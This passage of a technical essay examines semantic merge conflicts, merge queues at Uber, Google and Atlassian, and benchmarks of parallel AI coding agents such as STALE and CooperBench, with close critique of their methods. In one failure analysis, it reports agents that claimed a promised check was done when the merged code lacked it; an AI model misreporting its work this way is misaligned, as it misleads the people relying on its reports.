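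SubmitQueue also identifies unrelated changes so that they don't have to wait for each other. It uses the build system's record of the program's components and the dependencies between them. Two changes may conflict if they affect the same component, either directly or through something it depends on. But comparing the lists of components each change affects can miss conflicts. For example, one change might edit a library while another makes an app use that library for the first time. The first affects only the library and the second only the app, so the lists don't overlap. Yet the merged app uses the edited library, a combination that neither change produced alone. SubmitQueue checks for such cases whenever a change alters the dependencies, which 7.9% of changes to the iOS repository did over five months.

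This is a working version of the dependency graph that Li and colleagues' guarantee requires. It has the weakness they warned about, since two services that share a database table may have no declared link. The iOS app's deep dependencies also meant few changes were independent, which limited how many the queue could merge in parallel.

According to *CI at Scale* (2025), Uber's SubmitQueue now processes tens of thousands of changes a month from over 4,000 engineers in six main monorepos. Uber says later improvements cut the system's use of testing machines by 53% and waiting times by 37%.

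Language models cannot yet reliably replace this machinery. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) gave six models queues of interacting pull requests and asked them to work out how the requests were related, choose a large subset that was safe to merge, and put it in a workable order. Three models outscored the best method that handled requests one after another, but only 8 of 324 runs got everything right.

### Google tests after merging

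Google accepts that its main branch will sometimes fail tests. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company's programmers committed a change every second on average, and that even Google could not run every affected test on every change. The company runs a limited set of tests before a change merges. Afterwards, it periodically picks one version of the main branch and runs all tests affected by changes since the last round. In 2017, a round started about every 45 minutes at busy times, and some results took up to nine hours.

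A fault has time to spread before anyone fixes it. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) write in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* that a broken test usually starts failing one to two hours after the change that broke it. Another program then searches for the responsible change, and it can take four hours or more before the developer hears about the problem or Google reverts the change. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would newly fail. Running the quarter of tests most likely to fail about every 20 minutes would find 85% of the breakages, compared with 56% for a random quarter, and would cut the median time to detection from 107 minutes to 37.

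Their three months of data contain about 20,000 separate breakages, or roughly 220 a day, at a company that merges tens of thousands of changes daily. Many were probably not semantic conflicts, because Google runs only some tests before merging, so a change that is faulty on its own can also reach the main branch. Memon and colleagues found that files changed by three or more developers within a short time were significantly more likely to cause breakages than files changed by two. Interference between the changes could explain this, but files that many people edit may also be harder to change correctly.

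Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random on the same code, make every such count less certain. Google found some flakiness in almost 16% of its tests, and flaky tests were involved in about 84% of the cases in which a passing test started to fail. They also cause false failures in merge queues. If a project has 200 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about 2% of runs of the full suite will fail even when the code is sound. That alone would account for the failure rate in the batching example, and the queue would be removing sound changes.

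Large tests are the most likely to be flaky. In one week at Google, 14% of large tests were flaky, compared with 0.5% of small ones. Large tests are also the most likely to run code from several changes together, so programmers have the most reason to dismiss failures in the tests best placed to reveal a semantic conflict.

Because of this uncertainty, Google automatically reverts a change only when it breaks at least ten test targets (each a test or build that the system runs as a unit). Most of the changes that Google's search identifies as culprits break fewer than ten, so a person has to deal with them.

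### Records from merge queues

Atlassian's account contains the closest thing to a count of semantic conflicts in a working company. More than 800 developers work on Jira and merge over 300 changes a day. Before the team adopted a merge queue, semantic conflicts caused 7% to 10% of its continuous-integration failures and three to five internal incidents a week. Afterwards, they caused almost none of the failures, and the incidents became rare.

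The 7% to 10% is a share of failures, so it can't be compared with the per-merge rates from replay studies, but the incidents allow a rough comparison. At 300 merges on each of five working days, three to five incidents a week are one per 300 to 500 merges, or 0.2% to 0.3%. This lies between the 0.11% that Shen and colleagues found and the 9.3% in Brun and colleagues' three projects. The true conflict rate was probably higher, since conflicts that nobody noticed or that somebody quickly fixed may never have become incidents. Atlassian sells the product it describes and gives no raw counts.

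*State of Merge Queues* (Danjou, 2026) analysed 153,000 merges at about 160 organisations over 90 days, using data from Mergify, another seller of merge queues. It estimated how many of these merges would have broken the main branch without a queue. The estimated rate was 0.77% for teams of two to five engineers, 0.98% for teams of 6 to 15, 2.49% for teams of 16 to 40, and 12.5% for larger teams.

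These rates count every pull request in a failed batch, including those that didn't cause the failure. In private repositories, 5.1% of merged pull requests had been in a failed batch, and such batches held 5.8 pull requests on average. If one pull request caused each failure, about 0.9% of merged pull requests caused one. Large teams may use larger batches, which would raise their rate even if their changes conflicted no more often. A batch can also fail because of a flaky test.

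Danjou's most surprising result is that pull requests with signs of AI assistance were in failed batches 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the rest. The AI-assisted ones were larger on average, and they had the lower rate in 21 of the 27 repositories where the two rates differed. But here too, a pull request's result depends partly on what else was in its batch. Danjou also identified AI assistance by the marks that some tools leave in commits, so the comparison group includes an unknown amount of AI-written code. He doesn't claim that AI assistance caused the difference. Agents wrote the whole pull request in only a few hundred of the merges, too few to show how parallel agents affect one another.

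### What a green main branch certifies

Uber reports that its main branches have stayed green since it launched SubmitQueue, as expected from a queue that admits only versions that pass every build step. The admitted changes may still have interfered in ways those steps didn't detect. For example, a queue that ran only the two obvious tests would admit the price cache and bulk update described earlier.

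Uber had seen a larger failure of this kind. Before the launch of a new version of its rider app, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours bisecting the main branch to narrow the cause to a short list of changes. Meanwhile, new changes made the problem worse, so the company had to block further merges. A queue would have prevented this only if it had also run a speed test on the combined version.

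The merge queue itself can also break code. On April 23, 2026, an error in GitHub's merge queue produced incorrect commits when a group contained more than one pull request and the project squashed each into a single commit. Later merges silently undid earlier ones. GitHub counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. All the undone work remained in Git history, but GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically.

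### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Company records don't yet isolate the effects of autonomous agents. The makers of two large agent-run projects have described what went wrong, though neither counted the failures. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, which took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000.

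Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The agents had no other way to communicate, and no agent directed the rest. Textual conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

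The claims worked while there were many separate failing tests to fix. They stopped helping when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, because that was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the program switched some of them back to GCC to narrow the search. This let different agents fix different bugs in different files.

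Even after that, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required a more elaborate search. These were failures in the compiler's output, not conflicts between two agents' changes, but they show the same weakness in testing parts one at a time.

Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules to keep new commits from breaking old code. The problem eased, but he writes that new features and fixes still "frequently broke existing functionality" as the compiler approached the limits of the model's ability. He doesn't say how many of these regressions came from combining two sound changes, and an agent working alone can also break old features.

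A time-saving test option may have let some regressions through. By default, it ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent. With a 10% sample, an agent whose change broke a single test would miss the failure 90% of the time. All 16 samples together would include that test 81% of the time, so another agent would often be the first to see the failure, without knowing which change had caused it.

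### Cursor drops the requirement that every commit work

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on one codebase to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design much like Carlini's, in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents accomplished about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

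Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents of equal rank avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor next split the agents into planners, which broke the project into tasks, and workers, which carried out the tasks without contacting one another. In the final version, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, each worker has its own copy of the repository and reports to the planner that set its task. The report covers what the worker did and any concerns or departures from the plan, so a planner can learn of a problem that its workers can't see from their own tasks.

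For a time, Cursor used an "integrator" agent to check quality and resolve conflicts before work went into the shared version. The company removed it because it became a bottleneck with hundreds of worker agents. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct, because under that rule one small error, such as a change to a function that other code called, could halt the whole system. Many agents would then try to fix the error at once and overwrite each other's work. Without the rule, errors still appeared, but other agents soon fixed them.

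In a merge queue, a strict rule would force many test runs to restart at this speed. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, so if each commit needed 30 minutes of tests, 500 would be in testing at any moment. With a 2% failure rate, the chance that all 499 commits ahead of the last one would pass is about 1 in 24,000. Even with a 0.1% failure rate, at least one of them would fail 39% of the time, and the last commit's tests would have to restart.

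Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant", but he doesn't publish it or separate semantic conflicts from other errors. The agents wrote more than a million lines in about a week. Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, so it had no customers to report faults the agents missed. In a later run, agents split the program into many components. This left the repository badly broken at first, and the agents needed a few days to get it working again.

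For software that people will use, Lin suggests a separate green branch. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the shared version and repair it before release. At peak speed, a daily snapshot would include 24,000 new commits. Finding the commit that caused a fault by bisection would take only about 15 test runs, but the versions in between must run well enough to test, and fewer of them will if the system tolerates broken commits.

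## Experiments with agents that cannot see each other's work

Project records rarely show whether a failure came from the combination of two changes or from one of them. In an experiment, researchers can start two changes from the same base, keep both results and test every version. Xia and colleagues did this with STALE, the benchmark that contains the price-cache example.

In STALE, a "blind" agent works from the base without seeing the other change. An "informed" agent starts after the other change is finished and can read it. In some runs, a blind agent also gets a short message about the other change. A template generates this message from the finished change, so it is complete and accurate. Agents working at the same time couldn't send each other such a message, because neither change would be finished yet.

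The benchmark has three kinds of task, with very different results:

| Kind of task | One change | The other change | Result for blind agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A script alters up to four invented helper functions | An agent writes code that calls all four | Typically one failure per altered helper |
| Mined from history | An agent does the task of a past Django pull request | An agent does the task of another | Interference in 1 of 834 runs |
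| Constructed | A script alters a real Django helper | An agent writes a function that calls it | Interference in 105 of 108 runs |

### One failure for every changed helper

For the synthetic tasks, the researchers added four helpers (small functions that other code calls) to Django and asked an agent to write a short function around each one. Meanwhile, a script changed some of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of value they return. The expected output of the agent's functions stayed the same.

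When the script renamed helpers or added arguments, the blind agent's code failed on every changed helper. With three changed helpers, it failed three times in each of the eight runs. The informed agents had no failures with these changes, but they averaged 0.13 failures per run when the return type changed, even though they could see the new version.

The task nearly guarantees this result for agents that cannot see each other's work. An agent has to call a helper by the name in its own copy of the code, and even a much better programmer couldn't guess a new name that exists only in another agent's branch.

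A message of about 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words, cut the mean number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04. The 2.50 is the average of one, two, three and four failures, and it would have been higher if the script had changed more helpers. The drop to 0.04 is more informative because it means the agents could easily write compatible code once they had a few missing facts.

### Pairs of changes from Django's history

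To look for interference in real work, Xia and colleagues collected 685 merged Django pull requests. These formed 4,262 pairs that had edited at least one source file in common. The researchers kept a pair only if it met two conditions on a shared base:

- The developers' original patches merged without a textual conflict.
- Each pull request's tests failed on the base and passed once its own patch was added.

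The second condition matters because related pull requests often start from different versions. In one pair about HTTP headers, the later pull request started from a version that already contained a helper from the earlier one. Using that version as the base would have hidden any interaction between the two.

This left 417 pairs. For each pair, agents running on a GPT-5-class model did the two tasks separately, using descriptions that left out the solutions. The researchers then tested each patch alone and merged the two. The first results contained many apparent cases of interference, but nearly all of them came from the grading.

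One problem with the first procedure was that it ran different tests on different versions. Suppose A's task includes a test that checks whether the program still accepts an old date format, and B's patch breaks that format on its own.

| Version | Result of A's date test | Did the first procedure run it? |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Passes | Yes |
| B alone | Fails | No |
| A and B merged | Fails | Yes |

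A grader who sees only the first and last rows would blame the merge, although B had already broken the date format.

The other problem was that agents sometimes edited test files, which could keep the researchers from applying the official tests the same way to every version.

After Xia and colleagues corrected both problems, only one of the 834 runs showed interference, and it involved a single test. A newer model, GPT-5.5, produced none in 72 runs on the most closely linked pairs. The developers' original patches also passed all the official tests when merged.

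Software teams can easily make the same mistake. A team that runs a quick selection of tests on each pull request and the full suite on the main branch will also find failures that seem to come from merging. It has to run the failing tests on each change alone to identify the real conflicts.

### Scripted changes to real helpers

The third set of tasks uses 12 helpers from Django's code for handling text, HTML and web requests. A script makes one of the three kinds of change to a helper while GPT-5.5 writes a new function that uses it. Three runs for each combination of helper and change give 108 blind runs.

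One of the helpers, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent's task was to write a version that also removes spaces and hyphens:

```python
def phone2numeric_clean(phone):
    cleaned = str(phone).replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")
    return phone2numeric(cleaned)
```

The new function called an existing helper and worked on the base version of the code. The script renamed that helper in a separate change. Git merged the two changes without a conflict, but the new function failed with an undefined-name error because it still used the helper's old name. Such failures occurred in 105 of the 108 runs (97%) and with all 12 helpers.

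When the agent received a message describing the scripted change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. All 36 runs with a changed return type succeeded, but only 53 of the other 72 did. For some helpers the message helped in all nine runs, but it helped in only three of nine for `urlencode` and four of nine for `escape`. When the script had added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper too, which caused a textual conflict with the script's edit.

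Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which implies that about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs ended in a textual conflict. These conflicts are less dangerous than failures that follow a clean merge, because Git stops the merge and reports them.

### Why one result is 1 in 834 and the other 97%

The 97% has already begun to circulate without the other figure. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that STALE found interference in "the majority of tasks". That is true of the constructed tasks but not of the Django pairs, which make up far more of the runs.

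Much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. In the constructed tasks, one change always breaks a helper and the other always has to call it, so the 97% measures how often the resulting broken call fails a test.

The mined pairs had been through development and review, and the history behind the `phone2numeric` task shows the effect. Xia and colleagues linked the helper to two pull requests. One changed the parameters of a method called `as_sql`, and the other added code that called it. The two work together because the first developer kept existing calls to the method valid. The script in the constructed task made a breaking change instead.

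The selection removed other promising candidates. In a representative batch of pairs, it excluded about 36% because the two patches conflicted textually, 33% because their tests didn't behave as required on the shared base, and 17% because the patches didn't apply to a common base, leaving 14%. Pairs with textual conflicts may well contain semantic conflicts too, as Shen and Meng found when they read merges that Git couldn't complete.

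The test condition would also reject conflicts that a developer had already repaired. Suppose one pull request renames a function and the author of a later one adapts by calling the new name. The later patch fails on the old base, where only the old name exists, so the condition rejects the pair, even though two agents starting from that base might have recreated the original conflict.

The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Under the published formula, a test counts as interference only if it passes with each change alone and fails with both. But a test of `phone2numeric_clean` can't pass with the rename alone, because the new function doesn't exist there, so the formula, applied literally, would give zero for that task. The paper describes a different rule for the constructed tasks, where the agent's function has to pass alone, merge cleanly and fail after the scripted change.

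The mined pairs have the same problem. Their tests were selected because they fail without the matching patch, so most of A's tests will also fail when only B's patch is present. If Xia and colleagues applied the formula as written, they would have missed most cases in which merging broke one of the new features. The paper doesn't discuss this. Also running the tests on the base would solve the problem by separating the tests that B's patch broke from those that already failed without it. The result for the developers' own patches doesn't depend on the formula, since those patches passed all the official tests after merging.

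The denominator of 834 may also be too large. Interference can be detected only in runs where both agents solve their own tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many runs met this condition. If each agent succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the other, only about 409 runs would qualify. The rate would then be one in 409, which is still low but about twice the published rate.

### What would give a rate for everyday work

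Xia and colleagues warn that the constructed tasks don't measure how common interference is in practice, and the mined pairs don't either. A failure like those in the constructed tasks requires one change to break something and the other to depend on it. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) estimated how often agents do the first, finding potential breaking changes in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.18% of people's.

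It is unknown how often another open change depends on the broken part. If it were 1% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a conflict between two agents' pull requests would be about 2 × 11.3% × 1% = 0.23%. The factor of 2 is there because either pull request can contain the breaking change. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs, so about one such group in ten would have a conflict. At 0.1%, about one group in a hundred would.

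Data on which files agents edit can't supply the missing number, because two changes can conflict without sharing a file, as the price cache and the bulk update do. Subramanian and colleagues examined 577,045 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time and found that only 7.38% had edited a file in common. In a third of those pairs, the only shared files were configuration, documentation and the like. All of STALE's mined pairs share a source file, so they are more closely related than most everyday pairs.

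To measure the rate directly, researchers need agents' patches as they were before anyone reviewed or repaired them. Xia and colleagues ask for records that preserve the shared starting commit, each independent patch and the states in between. Researchers could then merge the patches and run the same tests on every version.

Some large collections contain part of this. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 635,886 sessions of agents running on GitHub's servers, including failed sessions and unmerged work. The logs record each file edit and command, but the dataset doesn't include the commits. Researchers would have to reconstruct each patch from the log, which Richards and colleagues say may be hard to do reliably. Nearly all the sessions also come from one product, GitHub's Copilot. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers a wider range of agents, with almost 18,000 sessions and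 more than 54,000 saved checkpoints. The developers who used these agents chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, annotated 1,062 runs in which a main agent could hand out work to others. They identified 804 coordination failures, of which 213 involved agents writing to the same or related files without coordinating. Only five came from a missing agreement about how two parts should fit together. In one of these, an agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, which the main agent had to resolve.

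That low count doesn't apply to agents that work for different developers. A main agent knows all the tasks and can define the shared parts before it divides the work. In one run, it wrote the common code and gave 20 sub-agents the interface to use. The five cases also came from the failures that the annotators labelled, so they don't give a rate per pair of changes.

Even with perfect records of agents' patches, good tests would still be necessary. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that existing tests ran only 27.0% of the executable lines that agents changed in Python projects, and 61.5% in Java projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any of the changed lines. Agents added or changed tests in about half of the pull requests that altered program code.

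### When the shared part doesn't exist yet

In STALE's controlled tasks, the agent relies on a helper that already exists. Agents can also disagree about something that neither has written yet. Mediratta and colleagues built 70 pairs of tasks of this kind, which they call complementary, from real projects. In a simplified example, one agent writes a function that looks up data and returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. (A Python list keeps items in order, while a dictionary finds each item by a key, such as a name.)

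Claude Opus 4.8 solved 86% of the pairs it was tested on when a single agent received both requests, and 57% when two agents worked without knowing about each other. Six other combinations of models and coding tools averaged 72% with one agent and 53% with two. Across all setups with parallel Opus agents, including those that allowed messages, the changes merged cleanly in 53% of the failures on these tasks but had mismatched names, function parameters or data formats.

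One pair concerned a program that identifies network devices. The first agent had to make it recognise a certain brand of switch, and the second had to choose the right software labels for whatever hardware the program recognised. The second agent found no support for the switch in its copy, so it added that support itself. Git reported a conflict, but keeping both versions would have listed the device twice.

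The benchmark also has 85 pairs in which the two requests require incompatible edits to the same code. The researchers tested Opus on 50 of them. Two agents unaware of each other solved 16%, compared with 62% for a single agent. When the agents could debug their work with the official tests, a single agent solved 98%, while two agents, each with the tests for its own task, solved 38%. Git reported a textual conflict in nearly all the cases where each agent's change worked alone but the combination failed, so most of these failures would be noticed.

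Mediratta and colleagues chose only pairs that required coordination, so they don't offer these figures as an estimate of how common such problems are.

### Two agents write one class

Agents might agree more often if they had a better description of the finished program. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this with 51 small programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, which combines data with the functions that use it, called methods. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, each wrote half of the methods. A program then joined the halves and ran the tests.

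The two agents had to store the class's data in the same way, but one was told to use lists and the other dictionaries. Neither could see the constructor, the method that sets up the data. For comparison, a single agent that saw the constructor and had no preferred structure wrote the whole class. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

| What the specification contains | One agent | Two agents |
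|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions that name the data structures, with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and parameters | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Less detailed specifications lowered the scores of both arrangements by about the same amount, leaving the two agents roughly 30 to 35 points behind at every level of detail. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced a similar pattern in three repeated runs.

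Part of the gap came from hiding the constructor. In an experiment on 50 tasks, Chacón Sartori showed it to both agents and told them not to change it. Averaged over all four levels of detail, the two agents then passed 56.6% of the tests, compared with 72.3% for one agent. He concludes that the remaining 15.7 points come from the difficulty of working independently, not from the opposing instructions. But the two agents still had those instructions, and the single agent didn't. Separating the two explanations would require a pair of agents with no preferred structure.

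Unlike STALE, the study also didn't test each half alone, so its failures include mistakes that one agent made independently of the other. The published code for one task, a class called `AssessmentSystem` that stores students' scores, contains an example. Under the specification, the method for adding a student takes a name, grade and major, but the agent wrote it to take a student number and a name. A test that supplies the three specified inputs would fail regardless of what the other agent wrote.

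### Finding a conflict and repairing it

Chacón Sartori also built a conflict detector that compares the code structure of the two halves without running them. It can detect, for example, that one agent stores `students` as a list and the other as a dictionary. A task counts as failed if the joined class passes fewer than half of its tests. When the specification gave only names and parameters, the detector flagged 30 tasks, 29 of which had failed.

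That is a precision of 97%, but 43 of the 51 tasks failed at that level, so flagging tasks at random would have been right 84% of the time. With the full specification, 18 tasks failed. The detector flagged 23 tasks, but only 10 of those had failed, because the agents' different structures often did no harm. The detector also misses conflicts that don't show in the structure, such as when two agents both use dictionaries but name the keys differently.

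In the last experiment, a "merger" agent received two halves of a class, written from only names and parameters, and had to combine them into one that worked. Chacón Sartori varied whether the merger had the full specification and whether it got the detector's report. The table shows the results for `AssessmentSystem` and for all 53 tasks in this experiment.

| Who produced the class | Specification | Conflict report | `AssessmentSystem`, tests passed | Average of 53 tasks |
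|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, without a merger | Full | None | 30 of 31 | 88.3% |
| A program that joined the halves | None | None | 0 of 31 | 0.0% |
| Merger agent | Names and parameters | No | 14 of 31 | 52.7% |
| Merger agent | Names and parameters | Yes | 2 of 31 | 52.7% |
| Merger agent | Full | No | 30 of 31 | 88.9% |
| Merger agent | Full | Yes | 30 of 31 | 82.3% |

When the merger had only names and parameters, the average was 52.7% with or without the conflict report. On `AssessmentSystem`, however, the number of passing tests fell from 14 to 2 with the report, so the report must have helped on some other tasks. With the full specification, the report made no difference on `AssessmentSystem` but lowered the average by 6.6 points. The paper gives no significance test for that drop, which could be due to chance.

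The full specification did help across tasks, raising the average by 36 points without a report and by almost 30 with one. This makes sense because a report can show the merger that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which one the tests require. The full specification for `AssessmentSystem` names the dictionary and shows what it should contain.

The merger may have rewritten each class instead of combining the two halves. It scored 88.9%, almost exactly what one agent scored by writing the class from the same specification. Given only names and parameters, it scored 52.7%, close to the 55.8% that one agent scored in the main experiment. Rewriting is practical for six methods but not for two large changes to a big program. The simple joining program passed none of the tests here, although joining passed 24.6% at the same level of detail in the main experiment, and the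 paper doesn't explain the difference.

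## Experiments with agents that talk or share a workspace

Without the ready-made messages that Xia and colleagues supplied, agents working at the same time have to guess what the others need to know, and tell them in time.

### Two agents and a message channel

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a program and each has one feature to add. In one example, an agent changes how a program saves images while its partner adds backups to the same saving step. The researchers wrote a combined solution for every group of features and checked that it passed all the tests, so the features are compatible. The features also overlap by design, and in 77.3% of the tasks their reference solutions conflict.

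Each agent works in its own copy of the code and can message its partner at any time. The message appears in the partner's prompt at the partner's next step. When both agents have finished, Git tries to merge their patches. If the merge fails, a small language model tries to resolve trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

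Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The paper's abstract reports a smaller drop, 30%, because it averages over five models. The success rate fell by as much as half for the three strongest models, which included MiniMax-M2, and by less for two Qwen models that solved few tasks even with a single agent.

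A task can fail because an agent wrote its own feature badly, not only because of a semantic conflict. To separate the two, Khatua and colleagues, in the version of their paper for COLM in October 2026, looked at tasks where each agent could solve its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half the time as a pair, though those failures include textual conflicts. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for agents, so splitting the work was not the main obstacle.

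The researchers also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. None of these percentages is a whole number of tasks out of 46, so each was probably calculated from some number of trials other than 46. If every agent has its own feature, some decline is expected because more features have to work. If two features both work 68.6% of the time, and features succeed or fail independently, three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the additional agents interfered with each other.

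### Where to edit and what the code should do

Messages reduced textual conflicts significantly for four of the five models. But pairs with a message channel didn't complete significantly more tasks than pairs without one, even though they spent up to 20% of their steps communicating.

Khatua and colleagues' explanation is that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. Two agents can avoid a textual conflict by agreeing on who changes which lines. When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise, and agents in successful runs mentioned line numbers more often. But dividing the lines doesn't ensure that the code works together. In one case, two agents divided the lines without overlap and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

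To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the logs of 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent didn't take account of what its partner had said | 42% | A planned to call a function that B was writing, B said where the code would go, and A then worked as if it would not exist |
| An agent didn't keep a promise | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it as done, but the merged program didn't contain it |
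| The agents didn't exchange the information they needed | 26% | A asked which of two approaches B preferred, and B never answered |

With only 50 runs, the order of the causes is uncertain. But in roughly three quarters of them, the agents had exchanged the relevant information or made the relevant promise, so a better channel alone would not have prevented those failures. Broken promises were hard to notice because the agents worked in separate copies and couldn't inspect code on each other's branches. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste exact function definitions into their messages, so that a partner can build on them and check the merged code against them.

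### Later scores on the same tasks

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are models from 2025. In May 2026, the benchmark's website published results for GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). A single agent completed 56% of the tasks and two agents completed 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pairs were only slightly faster, with a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent, which ran on a busier machine. Pairs in which one agent led and integrated the other's work completed 61% to 62% of the tasks.

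In this newer setup, agents could also fetch each other's branches through Git. The two patches conflicted in 56% of pairs, were identical in 32%, and differed but merged cleanly in only 13%. According to the site, identical patches are a failure in which both agents end up with one feature and lose the other, and after a conflict the grader applies only the first agent's patch, which lacks the second feature. If both were always true, at most 13% of the pairs could have passed, but 51% did. Many agents must therefore have put both features into one patch, so the 51% partly measures how well an agent can combine two pieces of work before submitting them.

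Most of the remaining failures were easy to notice. In 72% of the failed pairs, no test ran, usually because the patch didn't apply or the program couldn't load its modules.

Some of the tasks are broken. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 pairs for this reason, so earlier scores on the full set may be too low. Its system, also called Relic, completed 79.1% of the remaining 469. After something goes wrong, the agents propose rules, such as a review for every change to a shared interface, and the software enforces the rules that the group adopts. On 47 pairs where Du and colleagues could compare arrangements with the same model, Relic completed 28 and a single agent completed 26, which is too small a difference to show that two agents with enforced rules do better than one.

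### Agents that don't share a goal

CooperBench agents know from the start that they have a partner. Mediratta and colleagues studied agents that receive separate requests from different developers, and varied how much each agent knew about the other. Besides the complementary tasks described earlier, they used contradictory ones, whose two requests lead to incompatible edits although a third version can satisfy both. Suppose one developer wants a list of names sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants it in descending order:

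| Version | Code |
|---|---|
| Base | `sorted(names)` |
| Agent A | `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` |
| Agent B | `sorted(names, reverse=True)` |
| Both requests met | `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=True)` |

The table below shows how often the final program met both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The open-weight columns average the results for three models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, each run on all 155 tasks in two coding tools.

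| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two at once, with free messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
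| Two at once, agreeing on each change by message | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Messages helped more on complementary tasks, where the agents mainly had to agree on a name or a data format. On contradictory tasks, the best messaging setup for Opus, which gave each agent its own inbox, reached 32%. Weighted by price, it used more than twice as many tokens as a single agent.

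Unlike the CooperBench agents, these agents mostly discussed the right subject. In 88% of the conversations on contradictory tasks, they talked about the code that both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But the agents often read messages too late. They read fewer than a quarter before their first edit and left about a third unread. CooperBench's software put each message straight into the recipient's prompt, whereas these agents had to check for messages themselves and did so mainly at the beginning and end of their work.

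Some pairs agreed in time on a design that would have worked, but still failed. In some of these pairs, the two agents used different variable names or quotation marks, which caused a textual conflict. In others, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

Success rose most when each agent also saw the other's request. On contradictory tasks, the agents named one of themselves as the owner of the disputed code in 85% of these conversations, and the share of runs with a textual conflict fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Agents may name an owner more readily on easier tasks, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which works for two agents but loses the benefit of having a second one.

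Agents working one after the other did nearly as well as one agent given both requests, and used about as many tokens as agents working in parallel. Working in sequence takes longer, because the second agent can't start until the first has finished. The second agent may also overwrite the first agent's work, which happened in 23% of the hand-offs on contradictory tasks. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the overwrite rate from 15% to 30% across both kinds of task. Judging from the logs, agents seem to have compared their predecessor's edits with their own request, decided they were failed attempts, and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and extended it.

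### Writing into one live document

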